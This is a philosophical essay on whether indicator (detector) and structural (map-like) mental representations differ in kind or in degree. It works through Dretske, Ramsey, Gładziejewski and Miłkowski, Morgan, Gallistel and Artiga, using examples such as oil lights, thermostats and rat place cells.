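# Structural and Indicator Representations: A Difference of Kind or of Degree?

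## Detectors, maps and the question that divides them

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a mental representation is an internal state or structure that stands for something else, such as a predator, a temperature or the layout of a neighbourhood. Explanations of perception, memory and planning rely heavily on such representations, and philosophers have two main accounts of how one physical thing could come to stand for another. On the first account, a state represents a thing because it occurs reliably when that thing is present. Philosophers call such a state an indicator, a detector or a receptor. On the second, a structure represents because relations among its parts or states match relations in the world, and philosophers call it a structural representation. They disagree about whether the two differ in kind or only in degree.

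The oil warning light on a dashboard is a simple example of an indicator. When the light works, a switch in the engine keeps it on while the oil pressure is below a set level and off otherwise. The light's colour and position on the dashboard don't have to match anything about the oil. The light can fail by coming on when the pressure is normal or by staying off when it is low.

A street map seems to work differently from a detector. It doesn't change when the driver reaches the station. A good map gets the arrangement of places right, so the station symbol lies between the symbols for the bridge and the church, as the station does in the town. A single dot cut out of the map is therefore useless. A bad map may put the church on the wrong bank of the river and still get every street right.

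The same few terms describe both cases. The vehicle is the physical thing that represents, here the lit lamp or the printed sheet. Its content is what it represents, such as "oil pressure is low". The target is the thing in the world that the representation is about, such as this engine's oil or this town. An old map's target is still the town, even if its content no longer fits it. The consumer is whatever reads the vehicle and acts on it. For a lamp or a road map, the consumer is a driver, who already has a mind. A brain contains no driver, and Morgan (2013) points out in *Representations gone mental* that a theory that put a little interpreter there would only start a regress. The consumer has to be another mechanical process, such as the circuit that moves a frog's tongue.

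### Indication

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the idea of an indicator its best-known form, in terms of conditional probability. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, sets out the definition. A state R indicates a condition C when

Pr(C | R) = 1,

that is, when the laws of nature and the normal working of the channel between the two guarantee that C holds whenever R occurs. (C must also be less than certain beforehand, or R would add nothing.) The condition runs in one direction only. A lamp that never lights falsely satisfies it even if the lamp sometimes fails to light, because a missed case lowers Pr(R | C) and leaves Pr(C | R) alone.

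The formula also does not mention causes. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) describe bacteria that steer by magnetosomes, internal structures that respond to magnetic north. North reliably correlates with the oxygen-free water in which these bacteria thrive, so the magnetosomes guide them to that water, although the water has no effect on the magnetosomes.

A probability of exactly one is a very strict demand. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that real instruments do not meet it. His case was the Geiger counter: anyone who runs a serious counting experiment expects some false alarms and some misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that the clicks carry no information. Strictly, only the false alarms count against the formula, but they are enough. Dretske later loosened his position. Dennett, Dretske and colleagues (1994), in *The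 explanatory role of information*, turn to mutual information, a statistical measure of how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; R) = Σ Pr(c, r) log₂ [ Pr(c, r) / (Pr(c) Pr(r)) ],

where the sum runs over the possible values of C and R. The measure is zero when the two are independent and grows by degrees as they become more closely tied, so a lamp with an occasional false alarm still carries information about the oil.

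The strict definition has the odder consequence that a state cannot indicate falsely. If a state in an animal's brain becomes active around cows and occasionally around a horse, then it always indicated the disjunction "cow or horse", not cows. Yet the capacity to be wrong is close to the centre of what anyone means by representation. Dretske therefore added a second requirement, that the system must recruit the state for some task because of what the state indicates.

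Rupert explains how learning can do this. The farmhand acts on the state by fetching a milking stool. The act is rewarded when a cow is there, and the reward strengthens the link between the state and the act. Because the reward depended on cows rather than horses, the state acquires the function of indicating cows. From then on, if a horse sets it off, the result is a mistake. Natural selection can also do the recruiting, as an engineer did for the oil light. Morgan's example of selection is a type of cell in the frog's retina that responds most strongly to small, dark, moving dots. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who described these cells in 1959, called them bug detectors. On Dretske's account, the cells deserve the name if selection connected them to the tongue because they respond reliably to bugs.

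### Resemblance between structures

The simplest way for one thing to resemble another is to share a property with it, as a wax head shares the shape of the head it portrays. Philosophers call this first-order resemblance. It fails as a general account of how the mind represents things, because a mental image of an orange is not orange in color.

Second-order resemblance holds when relations among the parts or states of one thing mirror relations among the parts or states of another, as distances on a street map mirror distances on the ground. The two things need not share any property. The mirrored relations can also be of different sorts. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and the order among its curvatures mirrors the order among temperatures. Nor does the resemblance have to be visible. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whom Morgan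 quotes, gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but works like one in the respects that matter.

Two notions from mathematics make this exact. Take three towns on a north–south road, with A farthest north, then B, then C. Let R be the relation "is at least as far north as", which holds among towns, and let S be the relation "is at least as high on the page as", which holds among dots on a map. A detailed map has three dots, and a mapping f pairs each town with its own dot. The mapping is an isomorphism if it leaves no town or dot unpaired, gives no two towns the same dot, and satisfies, for every pair of towns x and y,

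R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y)).

Now take a coarser map with only two dots. A and B lie close together, so the mapmaker gives them one dot between them and puts a second dot lower down for C. The new mapping g still preserves the relation, in the sense that

if R(x, y), then S(g(x), g(y)).

It no longer works backwards. The shared dot is at least as high as itself, so the sheet is compatible with B's lying north of A, which is false. A mapping of this weaker sort is a homomorphism: it preserves relations but may send several elements to one, and so it can lose detail. (The choice of relation matters. Had R been "is strictly farther north than", the two-dot map would have failed, since A lies strictly north of B and no dot lies strictly above itself.)

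Several philosophers prefer homomorphism to isomorphism as an account of representation because useful maps leave things out. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that an internal model that matched its target too closely would take too much time and computation to run, and might fit accidents of past experience that don't help predict the future.

### Why resemblance needs a user

Structural resemblance is very easy to find. The three dots that fit towns A, B and C fit any three siblings in order of age just as well, or any three rivers in order of length. A real map has more structure, but a rough plan of one small town, with a high street, a river and a crossroads, will also fit many others. Morgan observes that the pattern of connections on a New York subway map might also match the pattern among some group of neurons in the reader's brain, but nobody thinks it is a map of those neurons.

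The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already raised a related objection about the logic of resemblance in 1968. Everything resembles itself, and if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first. But a map does not represent itself, and a town does not represent its map. Appealing to homomorphism answers the point about symmetry, because a structure-preserving mapping can run from the town to a coarse map without one running back. However, everything still matches its own structure, and structural matches are still too easy to find. If matching structure were sufficient for representation, nearly everything would represent nearly everything else, a result that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call panrepresentationalism.

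The usual remedy is to require that some system exploit the correspondence between vehicle and target, so that its success depends on using that correspondence. For structural representations, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define exploitation causally. A system exploits a similarity when its strategy succeeds or fails because of how similar the vehicle and the target are, so that changing the degree of similarity, within limits, would change the degree of success. Their example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. The pattern of which place cells tend to fire together resembles the spatial relations among the corresponding places. They imagine an experimenter putting a rat in a maze it has learned and distorting this pattern. If the rat exploits the resemblance, it should get worse at finding food in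 proportion to the distortion. This is a thought experiment, and they offer no data from it. The subway map's match with somebody's neurons fails the test, since the match doesn't make any journey go better or worse.

The general idea of exploitation is not limited to maps, since Dretske's recruitment requirement plays much the same role for indicators. The frog eats because the cell's firing correlates with the presence of bugs. Both accounts therefore pair a correspondence with a use, and if the use mostly explains why something counts as a representation, it is reasonable to ask how much the choice of correspondence matters.

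### Representations or relays

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that internal models are representations and receptors are not. He asked what each thing that cognitive scientists call a representation does to justify the name, a demand he called the job description challenge. Receptors, in his view, fail to meet it because they are only causal relays. As Morgan recounts the argument, the infrared sensor in an automatic tap turns the water on, just as the handle of an ordinary tap does, and describing the sensor as a representation of hands adds nothing to the explanation. Recruiting a receptor for some use, he argued, does not make it a representation either. Someone may plant a tree where it will give shade at a certain hour, and so use the way its shadow depends on the sun, without ever using the shadow to find out where the sun is. Ramsey thought that internal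 models do meet the challenge. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, and the car can follow an S-shaped road because the groove has the same structure as the road and stands in for it. Ramsey read connectionism (the modelling of the mind with artificial neural networks) and much of neuroscience as theories that posit receptors almost everywhere but very few models. He concluded that these theories contain few real representations, and that if they succeeded, we would have to radically revise the ordinary view that people have thoughts about the world.

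Ramsey's challenge concerns representational status, or whether something is a representation at all. A dispute over whether the frog's cell represents a bug or a small dark dot concerns content and assumes that the cell represents something. Morgan illustrates the difference with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. The sensible reply is to ask why filtering counts as a representational job, and a theory of what the kidney's states are about would not answer that. Ramsey relied on common sense to judge status, taking a representation to be about something, to be capable of misrepresenting, and to have content with some bearing on what it causes.

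It is easy to confuse what makes something a representation with what determines its content, because the same idea often bears on both. In Dretske's account, recruitment turns an indicator into a representation and also narrows its content from "cow or horse" to "cow". Because resemblance is so common, it is unclear which town a rough map depicts, and also whether matching structure makes something a map at all. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2024) lists the search for a theory of content as a separate motive for interest in structural representations and sets it aside.

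Philosophers disagree about what separates the oil light from the street map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hold that the two differ in kind, and cite as support a thermostat that would still work if someone scrambled the order of the shapes its strip takes. One can accept a difference in kind without accepting Ramsey's verdict on detectors. Miłkowski, for example, criticises a book by Gładziejewski in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* (Polish for "madness, not method") for claiming that only structural representations are genuine. Morgan argues that there is only one kind, because anything that satisfies a careful definition of a receptor also satisfies a careful definition of a structural representation, and vice versa.

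A neighbouring view holds that the two differ in degree, with the oil light at the coarse end of a scale and the street map much further up. This view has some appeal because some devices fall in the middle. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, puts structural representations in the same family as liquid thermometers and clocks with hands. A thermometer can be seen as either a detector or a very simple map.

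Alternatively, "detector" and "map" may name two relations, correlation and structural match, instead of two classes of thing. Nicholas Shea has developed an account along these lines, which allows a single system to rely on both. A car's satellite navigation unit seems to do so. The state of its receiver correlates with the car's current position, its stored map matches the layout of the roads, and an error in either can cause a driver who trusts the unit to get lost.

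## The case for a difference in kind

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have a reason to distinguish maps from detectors. A philosopher who accepts Ramsey's argument that detectors are only causal relays can still treat internal models as the real representations. But if these structural representations turned out to be detectors, Ramsey's argument would apply to them too, and cognitive science might be left with no representations at all. Artiga accordingly counts Gładziejewski and Miłkowski among the philosophers who look for criteria that mere detectors fail and more sophisticated mechanisms meet.

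Their notion of structural resemblance comes from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004). A vehicle and a target resemble each other if at least some of the vehicle's parts and relations can be mapped one-to-one onto the target's, parts to parts and relations to relations, so that whenever a mapped relation holds among mapped parts of the vehicle, the corresponding relation holds among the corresponding parts of the target. The words "at least some" allow for simplification, so a map can leave out a town. Under a homomorphism, a coarse map can instead show two towns as one dot. The matched relations need not be of the same sort, as in a weather map, where the spacing of the isobars (lines of equal pressure) matches the steepness of pressure gradients in the air. Gładziejewski (2015) borrows this example from O'Brien and Opie in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*.

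According to the commentary *The content causation problem and second-order resemblance relations*, O'Brien also thinks a theory of content should explain how the relation between inner vehicles and the things they represent lets a creature respond selectively to those things. He holds that only a resemblance theory, not one based on causal links, can do this. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski need only the narrower claim that resemblance plays a role in maps that it doesn't play in detectors.

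### The scrambled thermostat

One difficulty is that detectors can also resemble their targets. A thermostat's strip bends as the temperature changes, so it looks like a very simple map of temperature. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept this resemblance but deny that the thermostat uses it.

An ordinary strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. They imagine an intervention that breaks this pattern, so that at 33 °C the strip takes a shape closer to its 17 °C shape than to its 34 °C shape. They argue that the thermostat still works as long as the strip takes this new shape because the room is at 33 °C, and the shape puts the furnace into whatever state suits a room at 33 °C.

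On this view, only each shape's own causes and effects matter. Cloakroom tickets work the same way. The attendant could number them in any order, as long as each ticket still matched the right coat. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call the resemblance in a detector epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present but plays no part in making the device work.

With a street map, by contrast, if a printer swaps the symbols for the station and the church, a visitor who wants to walk from one to the other sets off in the wrong direction. The visitor works out the route from where the station symbol lies relative to the bridge, the river and everything else on the map, so the symbol has no instruction of its own that would still work after the swap. For this reason Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat the whole map as the vehicle, although they allow that for other purposes one might follow Ramsey and treat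 the individual symbols as vehicles.

The thermostat example depends heavily on the proviso about the furnace. A thermostat whose strip bends oddly at 33 °C will control the heating properly only if its switch responds correctly to the odd shape, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski stipulate that it does without describing such a switch. (Nirshberg and Shapiro contest the example in their argument for a continuum.) Still, a device that fits the description is easy to design. A digital thermostat could store an arbitrary code for each temperature and look up "on" or "off" in a table. Shuffling the codes and the table entries together would not affect the room's temperature. So the relations among a detector's states can make no difference to how it works, even if they do matter in some thermostats.

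### Success and the degree of match

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tie similarity to success rather than to behaviour. Changing the firing pattern among a rat's place cells will change where the rat goes in any maze, but whether the change helps the rat, harms it or makes no difference depends on the maze. If an experimenter altered the pattern and then rebuilt the maze to match, the rat would take different turns and find just as much food. So no firing pattern is good in itself, but a closer match between pattern and maze should go with greater success, at least up to the point where the burden of extra detail outweighs its benefit.

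In the rat experiment they imagine, distorting the pattern should therefore make the animal worse at finding food only by reducing the pattern's match with the maze. If the procedure simply made the rat sluggish, the result would not be evidence about maps. The rat should also be unable to steer by landmarks instead, and the usual navigation tests provide no reliable ones.

The same test should give a different result for a device like the digital thermostat. Its codes can be rearranged without affecting the room's temperature, as long as each code keeps the same cause and effect. The thermostat would fail only if the correlation between a code and a temperature weakened, for instance because of a faulty sensor. The rat experiment would therefore support a difference in kind only if a detector subjected to the same distortion still worked.

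### Who or what steers

The other difference they propose concerns the source of control. Two people cross a city to the same address. One has walked the route so often that she no longer plans it. She turns left when she sees the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that one can explain the regular walker's success by listing what she meets on the way and how she reacts. Such a list would not explain the visitor's success, because his turns depend on a stored map and on what the navigation system computes from it. They compare detectors to the regular walker and structural representations to the visitor's device.

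They say the device provides endogenous control, which means that the next step in a process depends on the internal set-up of the representing system and not only on what the target is doing. The vehicle correspondingly has functional freedom, in that the target may influence how the vehicle changes but doesn't determine the changes. For example, the device can use its stored map to compute a route through a city that the car won't reach for another week.

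Causal contact with the target does not distinguish indicators from structural representations. The magnetosomes that guide bacteria to oxygen-free water have no contact with that water, yet Gładziejewski and Miłkowski classify them as detectors because they only react to something that correlates with it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also imagine a system that has no senses but is guided well by an internal process that unfolds in step with outside events. An observer might mistake it for a detector, not very different from a thermostat. A tide clock comes close to this imagined system. Its hand goes round about once every 12 hours and 25 minutes, in step with the tide, though it has no connection to the sea.

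A structural representation must do more than run under its own control, since a metronome does that without being a model of anything. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require the system to exploit a similarity between the internal process and its target. They expect structural representations to be good at off-line use, and cite hippocampal sequences as a likely example, but they don't treat this ability as the dividing line. They allow that a detector might also work off-line in a thin sense, because the chain of causes leading to it might be so slow that its target has gone by the time it responds.

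Some defenders of a difference in kind expect real systems to combine structural representations with indicators, because a model with no outside input could become inaccurate and have no means of correction. Their example is predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input from an internal model of that input's causes. The senses act as indicators of a sort because they depend reliably on the environment, and any mismatch between prediction and input is used to correct the model. Finding both kinds of representation in one brain is therefore no objection to the distinction between them.

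I would not put much weight on the walkers, though, if the aim is a sharp boundary. 

The regular walker turns right at the second crossing, so something in her head has to keep count of crossings. On the way home she passes the same church and turns the other way. Even her familiar route involves some endogenous control, and the visitor still has to look out for traffic and street signs, so the two differ in how much of the control is internal.

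### Rupert's defence of indicators

Rupert objects that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski underrate what an indicator can do. In the last chapters of *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske describes how indicators contribute to many forms of behaviour as parts of a larger cognitive system. Anyone who treats them as mere triggers, like the tap below the kneecap that makes the leg kick, needs to explain where Dretske went wrong.

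Rupert's example is a type of cell in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that such cells respond selectively to edges at particular angles, and Ramsey uses them as a leading case of detectors in cognitive science. Edges are not tied to any single behaviour. The cells' activity is one early step in a long process that builds a partial model of the scene. Because a person can see edges, she can see a table, and she can then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep out an intruder. Rupert adds that the visual system also uses some of its detectors in imagination.

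This counts against the claim that detectors simply produce responses suited to the circumstances. It counts less against the idea that the target controls the detector, since in ordinary seeing the edge still determines whether the cell fires. The flexibility comes from later processing, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could say that the structural representation is the model of the scene found there. But the source of control would then be a feature of the whole system, and one could no longer tell from a single vehicle and its target which kind of representation it was. Rupert thinks there is ample evidence that brains use maps, and wants only to show that unstructured detectors can be mental representations too.

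### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski's earlier account asked for more. He wanted to answer Ramsey's job description challenge by saying what a part of a mechanism must do to function as a representation. He proposed four conditions, which he illustrated with Ramsey's groove-steered car and some more elaborate versions of it:

- Structural resemblance: the vehicle resembles its target in structure, and it can do its job only if it does. The groove has to match the bends in the track.
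- Action guidance: the vehicle guides a consumer that must suit its behaviour to conditions with which it has no direct contact. In the car, the consumer is the steering wheel, which follows the groove.
- Decouplability: the vehicle can guide action when neither it nor its consumer has a causal connection to the target. The groove meets this weak version. In the strong version the whole system is cut off from the target, as when a car tests miniature grooves on a model track before it sets off.
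- Error detection: the mechanism can register that the vehicle fits badly. A car might count its bumps against the sides of the track, or compare the readings of its distance sensors with readings from the trial run on the model.

The last two conditions are there because some things that are not representations also meet the conditions of resemblance and guidance. For example, a key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, but nobody would say that the key represents the lock.

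Gładziejewski holds that a mechanism qualifies if it meets all four conditions, because it is then sufficiently like a road map, his model of a clear case. No single condition is strictly necessary. A mechanism that meets only three might still be similar enough to qualify, so the list is not a definition and the account has no sharp lower limit. Miłkowski, reviewing Gładziejewski's book on the subject, objected that one of the conditions was too strong as first formulated and ruled out biologically plausible cases. In their joint paper, they describe their criteria as relatively minimal. They treat off-line use as something to expect of a structural representation, and error detection as a practical need that detectors help to meet.

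### Can a graded ingredient mark a difference in kind?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that structural similarity comes in degrees, and their causal analysis treats it as a variable that ranges from no similarity to a complete match in structure. They also describe a continuum of structural representations, which differ in how complex their relations and the operations on them are, in how far they work apart from the environment, and perhaps in how flexible their consumers are. The simplest might serve evolutionarily old abilities, and the most sophisticated might support human reasoning and imagination.

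None of this contradicts a difference in kind. For example, speed comes in degrees, but there is still a sharp difference between a parked car and a moving one. The boundary here is between systems whose success depends on structural similarity and systems whose success does not, and it can be sharp even though similarity comes in degrees. The rat's success should rise with the degree of similarity, over some range, while the digital thermostat's success stays the same however one arranges its codes.

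However, the slope of the line can vary too. Suppose that scrambling the relevant structure makes one animal lose nine-tenths of its food and another lose one-hundredth. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X alone would change Y. By that standard, both animals exploit structure. So would any device that depends on it even very slightly, which might include many things people ordinarily call detectors. One could require a steeper slope, but somebody would have to decide how steep, and a cut-off on a scale is much closer to a difference in degree than to a difference in kind.

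The source of control raises the same problem, since Gładziejewski and Miłkowski themselves credit structural representations with only "a certain degree" of functional freedom. The two tests can also give different answers. For example, a storm alarm might sound when air pressure has dropped by more than a set amount in three hours. It subtracts the current reading from an earlier one, so it would fail if the distances between its states were scrambled. Yet apart from storing old readings, the alarm only responds to air pressure. It therefore uses relations like a map but reacts to its surroundings like a detector. A strict division into two kinds requires one test to take priority. The better candidate is the test of whether relations between states affect how the system works, because there is at least a clear point at which they have no effect.

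## Morgan's argument that detectors already are structural representations

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguished structural representations from receptors partly in reply to Morgan, who had argued against Ramsey that there was no such distinction. Morgan took the most careful definitions of each that he could find and compared them condition by condition.

### Gallistel's functioning homomorphisms

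Structural matches are so common that something has to settle which of the many matching things a structure represents. Ramsey answered that the scientist's question settles it. On this view, a rat's internal map represents the rat's surroundings, rather than a group of stars in Andromeda with the same layout, because scientists posit the map to explain how the rat finds its way. Morgan finds this hard to accept, since it seems to follow that rats' maps had no definite content until people began to study rats.

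He prefers an account by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, on which facts about the animal settle the matter. A system A represents a system B if three conditions hold:

- Structural match: A is homomorphic with B.
- Causal link: causal relations between the two systems establish and sustain the match, so that variations in B influence variations in A.
- Use: A connects with the systems that control movement, and can guide the animal's behaviour towards B.

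Gallistel calls a structure that meets all three conditions a functioning homomorphism. The causal link explains why a rat's map represents the maze and not the reverse, since changes pass only from the maze to the map. The use condition helps rule out the map's representing stars in Andromeda, because the success of the rat's behavior does not depend on them. Ramsey could hardly reject the account as foreign to his own view, since he lists Gallistel's work on insects among his examples of theories that posit structural representations.

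### The argument step by step

Dretske's account of recruited indicators looks very different, because it doesn't mention structure at all. Morgan's case that the two accounts nevertheless coincide runs as follows:

1. The best account of structural representations is Gallistel's, which requires a structural match, a causal link and use.
2. The best account of receptors is Dretske's. It requires a reliable response to some condition, and recruitment to guide behaviour towards that condition.
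3. Dretske's requirements therefore already include Gallistel's causal link and use. Only the structural match is missing.
4. Whenever the states of one thing reliably vary with the states of another, there is a homomorphism between them.
5. A receptor's states reliably vary with its target, so a receptor has the structural match as well. Every receptor is a structural representation.
6. Anything that meets Gallistel's conditions responds to its target and guides behaviour towards it, as Dretske requires. Every structural representation is a receptor.

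The claim that every structural representation is a receptor depends heavily on Gallistel's causal link, which other defenders of structural representation do without. The groove in Ramsey's toy car has no such link, since it would keep its bends if a road crew straightened the road. The system without senses that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine has none either. A defender of maps could object that Morgan has turned maps into detectors by choosing a definition that already includes a detector. Morgan wanted the link because something must fix the target, but use alone might do that, since the groove keeps the car on this road and no other.

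Ramsey's argument has a problem even without this half of the equivalence. If every receptor is a structural representation, he can't dismiss receptors and keep structural representations.

### Oil lights and fuel gauges

To support the claim that reliable variation brings a homomorphism with it, Morgan starts with what he calls analog receptors, whose states vary in proportion to some quantity. The brain of a fruit fly contains thermosensors, neurons whose activity varies in this way with the surrounding temperature and which help the fly avoid extreme heat. Relations among their levels of activity mirror relations among the temperatures. Morgan compares thermosensors to measuring instruments. On the standard theory of measurement, one thing can measure another only if there is a homomorphism from the measured quantity to the states of the instrument, so anyone who denied that thermosensors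 have a homomorphism would have to deny that thermometers have one too.

Other detectors seem only to register whether something is present. Morgan calls these binary receptors, and his everyday examples are oil lights, smoke alarms and pregnancy tests. An oil light has just two states, but the definition of a homomorphism sets no minimum. Let R be the relation "is at least as low as" among oil pressures, let S be the relation "is at least as bright as" among states of the lamp, and let g pair each pressure with the state that the lamp takes at that pressure. Then, for any two pressures x and y,

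if R(x, y), then S(g(x), g(y)).

If the lamp is lit at pressure y, then x is low enough to light it too. If the lamp is unlit at y, it can't be any dimmer at x. The mapping sends every low pressure to "lit" and every other pressure to "unlit", much as the coarse map gave two towns one dot. A fuel gauge maps fuel levels to needle positions in the same way, but it has many more positions than the lamp has states. Morgan considers the lamp as much a measuring instrument as the gauge, though it distinguishes fewer levels.

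More generally, Morgan argues that homomorphisms hold at many levels of grain. Gallistel's requirements of a causal link and use narrow down which things a structure can represent, but they don't limit how coarse the match can be.

Morgan also doubts that the neurons known as feature detectors are binary. He cites a neural network that Lehky and Sejnowski built in 1988 to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond very much like the edge and line detectors in the visual cortex, yet their role in the network seemed to be extracting curvature. He adds that many neuroscientists now think feature detectors signal the size of the error between the brain's predictions and its sensory input, which is a quantity.

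The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has argued that homomorphisms hold only between mathematical structures, so it makes no sense to speak of a homomorphism between a lamp and some oil. Morgan leaves the issue open because the objection can't help Ramsey. If it succeeds, it rules out homomorphisms for maps as well as for lamps.

### Two clocks

The main worked example is the circadian clock, a biochemical mechanism found in almost every animal, with a cycle of roughly 24 hours. The clock generates its own rhythm, but daylight keeps adjusting it to keep it in phase with the day outside. The clock helps to time the many bodily processes and behaviours that succeed only at the right time of day.

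The clock meets Gallistel's conditions. Its phases match the times of day, daylight maintains the match, and the animal relies on the match to time its behavior. Morgan reports that Gallistel called the clock perhaps the simplest well-documented case of a functioning homomorphism between brain and world. The clock also meets Dretske's conditions, because it responds reliably to the cycle of day and night, and natural selection presumably gave it its role for that reason. Dretske, too, seems to have accepted it as a representation.

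Morgan contrasts it with the clock of a Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years. The fish still has a remnant of a circadian clock, with a period of 47 hours, and the remnant helps to regulate its metabolism. But on his description, the remnant doesn't respond to any outside system towards which it guides the fish's behaviour. It is therefore not a representation on either account. (If something outside the fish, such as regular mealtimes, turned out to set the clock, the verdict might change, but it would probably change on both accounts together.)

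The two clocks are consistent with the conclusion but give it little support. Gallistel and Dretske disagree about structure, whereas the cavefish's clock fails as a representation because it lacks a causal link, which both of them require. The ordinary clock has plenty of structure. Its phases recur in a fixed order at regular intervals, and it keeps running by itself through the night. If endogenous control is the test, it is more like a map than a thermostat is. So one could accept everything Morgan says about the ordinary clock and still deny that an oil light is a map.

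### What Morgan grants about degree

Someone might reply that detectors and maps still differ, but only by degree, just as some people are bald and others are not even though nobody can say how many hairs mark the boundary. Morgan accepts the comparison and agrees that there are real receptors, which are very simple functioning homomorphisms. He calls this true but irrelevant, because his dispute with Ramsey is about whether the difference separates representations from things that are not representations. The richness of a homomorphism affects how many distinctions the representation can make, which he calls its expressiveness, but he sees no reason to think that it affects whether something is a representation.

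It would therefore be misleading to list him simply as a defender of a difference in degree. Somebody who held that view might say that a street map is more of a representation than an oil light. Morgan's view is that the map can represent more, while the light is just as much a representation as the map. (His criterion is a liberal one, as he acknowledges.)

Morgan shows only that receptors and structural representations face the same objections. Ramsey used the tree planted for shade as an objection to Dretske. Morgan points out that the length of the tree's shadow is homomorphic with the height of the sun, so the example counts equally against Gallistel's account. Ramsey could answer that the person in the shade isn't using the shadow to guide any behaviour towards the sun. Dretske could give the same answer, since he too requires behaviour whose success depends on the thing indicated.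 A reader who finds neither answer convincing could reject both kinds of representation.

### Does the system use the homomorphism?

The weakest part of the argument is the move from having a homomorphism to using it. Gallistel requires a homomorphism that functions, and reliable variation guarantees only that one exists. Even that guarantee is worth very little. Take any device whose states depend on the temperature, however haphazardly. Let f give the state of the device at each temperature, and let R be any relation among temperatures. Now define a relation S among the device's states by the rule

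S(u, v) if and only if, for some temperatures x and y, f(x) = u, f(y) = v and R(x, y).

Whenever R(x, y) holds, S(f(x), f(y)) holds by definition, so f is a homomorphism. The digital thermostat with its shuffled codes passes this test, just as a mercury thermometer does. But in the thermometer, the physical relation "is longer than" between columns of mercury matches "is hotter than", while in the thermostat, S may be just a list of pairs that somebody drew up by looking at the temperatures.

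Morgan's argument therefore faces a dilemma. If S can be any relation, the structural match adds nothing to reliable variation, so every detector has one. If S must be a relation that affects how the system works, reliable variation no longer guarantees a match of the right sort, and some detectors will lack one.

Artiga offers two definitions that differ on this point. The looser one requires a structural match to help explain how a system succeeds by using certain states. The stricter one requires the match to help explain how the system succeeds by using both those states and the relations among them. His example is a cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasonic calls of hunting bats. Suppose the cell is either on or off, and fires 50 times as fast when on. One can map that ratio onto the ratio between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary background noise, so the cell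 takes part in a homomorphism and meets the looser definition.

He then imagines an injection that changes the ratio from 50 to 100, while the cell still switches on and off at the right moments. The cricket would escape from bats as often as before. The cricket uses the cell's two states but not the ratio between them, so the cell fails the stricter definition.

A defender of Morgan could point out that the injection preserves a coarser relation, since the cell still fires faster when it is on. But Artiga has another example that meets this reply, a photoreceptor whose firing rate varies with the brightness of the light. As with the scrambled thermostat, a list of each state's cause and effect is enough to explain how the photoreceptor works, and the order of the firing rates doesn't matter.

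Artiga thinks the two sides are probably using different definitions. Morgan is probably right if the looser definition is correct, but defenders of a difference in kind probably have a stricter one in mind. That seems fair, but the stricter definition is closer to what makes maps useful, since a list pairing dots with cities would not help anyone find the way from Paris to Berlin.

The argument from lists is also limited because it assumes that whatever reads the photoreceptor responds to each firing rate separately. Suppose one fruit fly flees whenever its thermosensors pass a fixed firing rate, while another compares each reading with the previous one and turns back if the air is getting hotter. Only the second fly uses the order among its firing rates. Yet both have analog receptors and avoid heat, so Morgan's description fits them equally well. Whether a detector is a structural representation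 on the stricter definition therefore depends on what the rest of the animal does with its states, not just on whether those states vary reliably with what it detects.

Gallistel may also have set a stricter condition on representation than Morgan's argument assumes. In a 1990 paper that Morgan quotes, he wrote that neural stand-ins represent only if they enter into combinatorial processes that yield valid inferences about what they stand for. Morgan thinks this differs only superficially from Gallistel's talk of guiding behaviour. Artiga, however, describes Gallistel as sorting functioning homomorphisms by the operations a brain performs on them. The numbers on football shirts are an example of the most impoverished sort, because the only operation they support is checking whether two numbers are the same. Path integration, in which an animal finds its way by combining several sources of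 information about its movements, is an example of a rich sort.

On this reading, the contrast between rich and impoverished separates genuine representations from the rest. An oil light on its own would then probably not qualify, and Gallistel's view would no longer support the claim that every receptor does. But he accepts the circadian clock as a representation, which suggests that his standard wasn't very demanding.

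### Maps and mental models

Morgan also tries to explain why the difference seems obvious to many people. He suggests that when they hear about structural representations, they think of mental models, which are states a person can call up and work with in thought, for instance to remember last summer or plan the next one. Craik had such states in mind when he wrote of an organism that tries out actions in its head, and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird used them to explain deductive reasoning. Mental models clearly differ from a single neuron that responds to slanted lines.

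But the usual definitions of structural representation leave out whatever makes mental models mental. The groove in the toy car meets Ramsey's definition, even though a toy car has no mind. Requiring offline use doesn't help, Morgan argues, because some plants turn their leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise.

Morgan finds the same confusion in Ramsey's book. When Ramsey rejects receptors, he says that real representations take part in something like learning or inference about the things they represent. But when he accepts the groove, he says that standing in for something doesn't depend on inference or learning. Morgan replies that receptors and structural representations both fail the first, more demanding standard and pass the second.

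Morgan still thinks that many animals, probably even insects, have mental representations, and that neuroscience is beginning to explain them. The research he cites suggests that remembering and imagining partly re-create activity in the cortical areas used in perception. Those areas contain feature detectors, so mental models may depend on the cells that Ramsey dismissed. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are more optimistic about the structural account, and expect its most sophisticated cases to qualify as "mental models".

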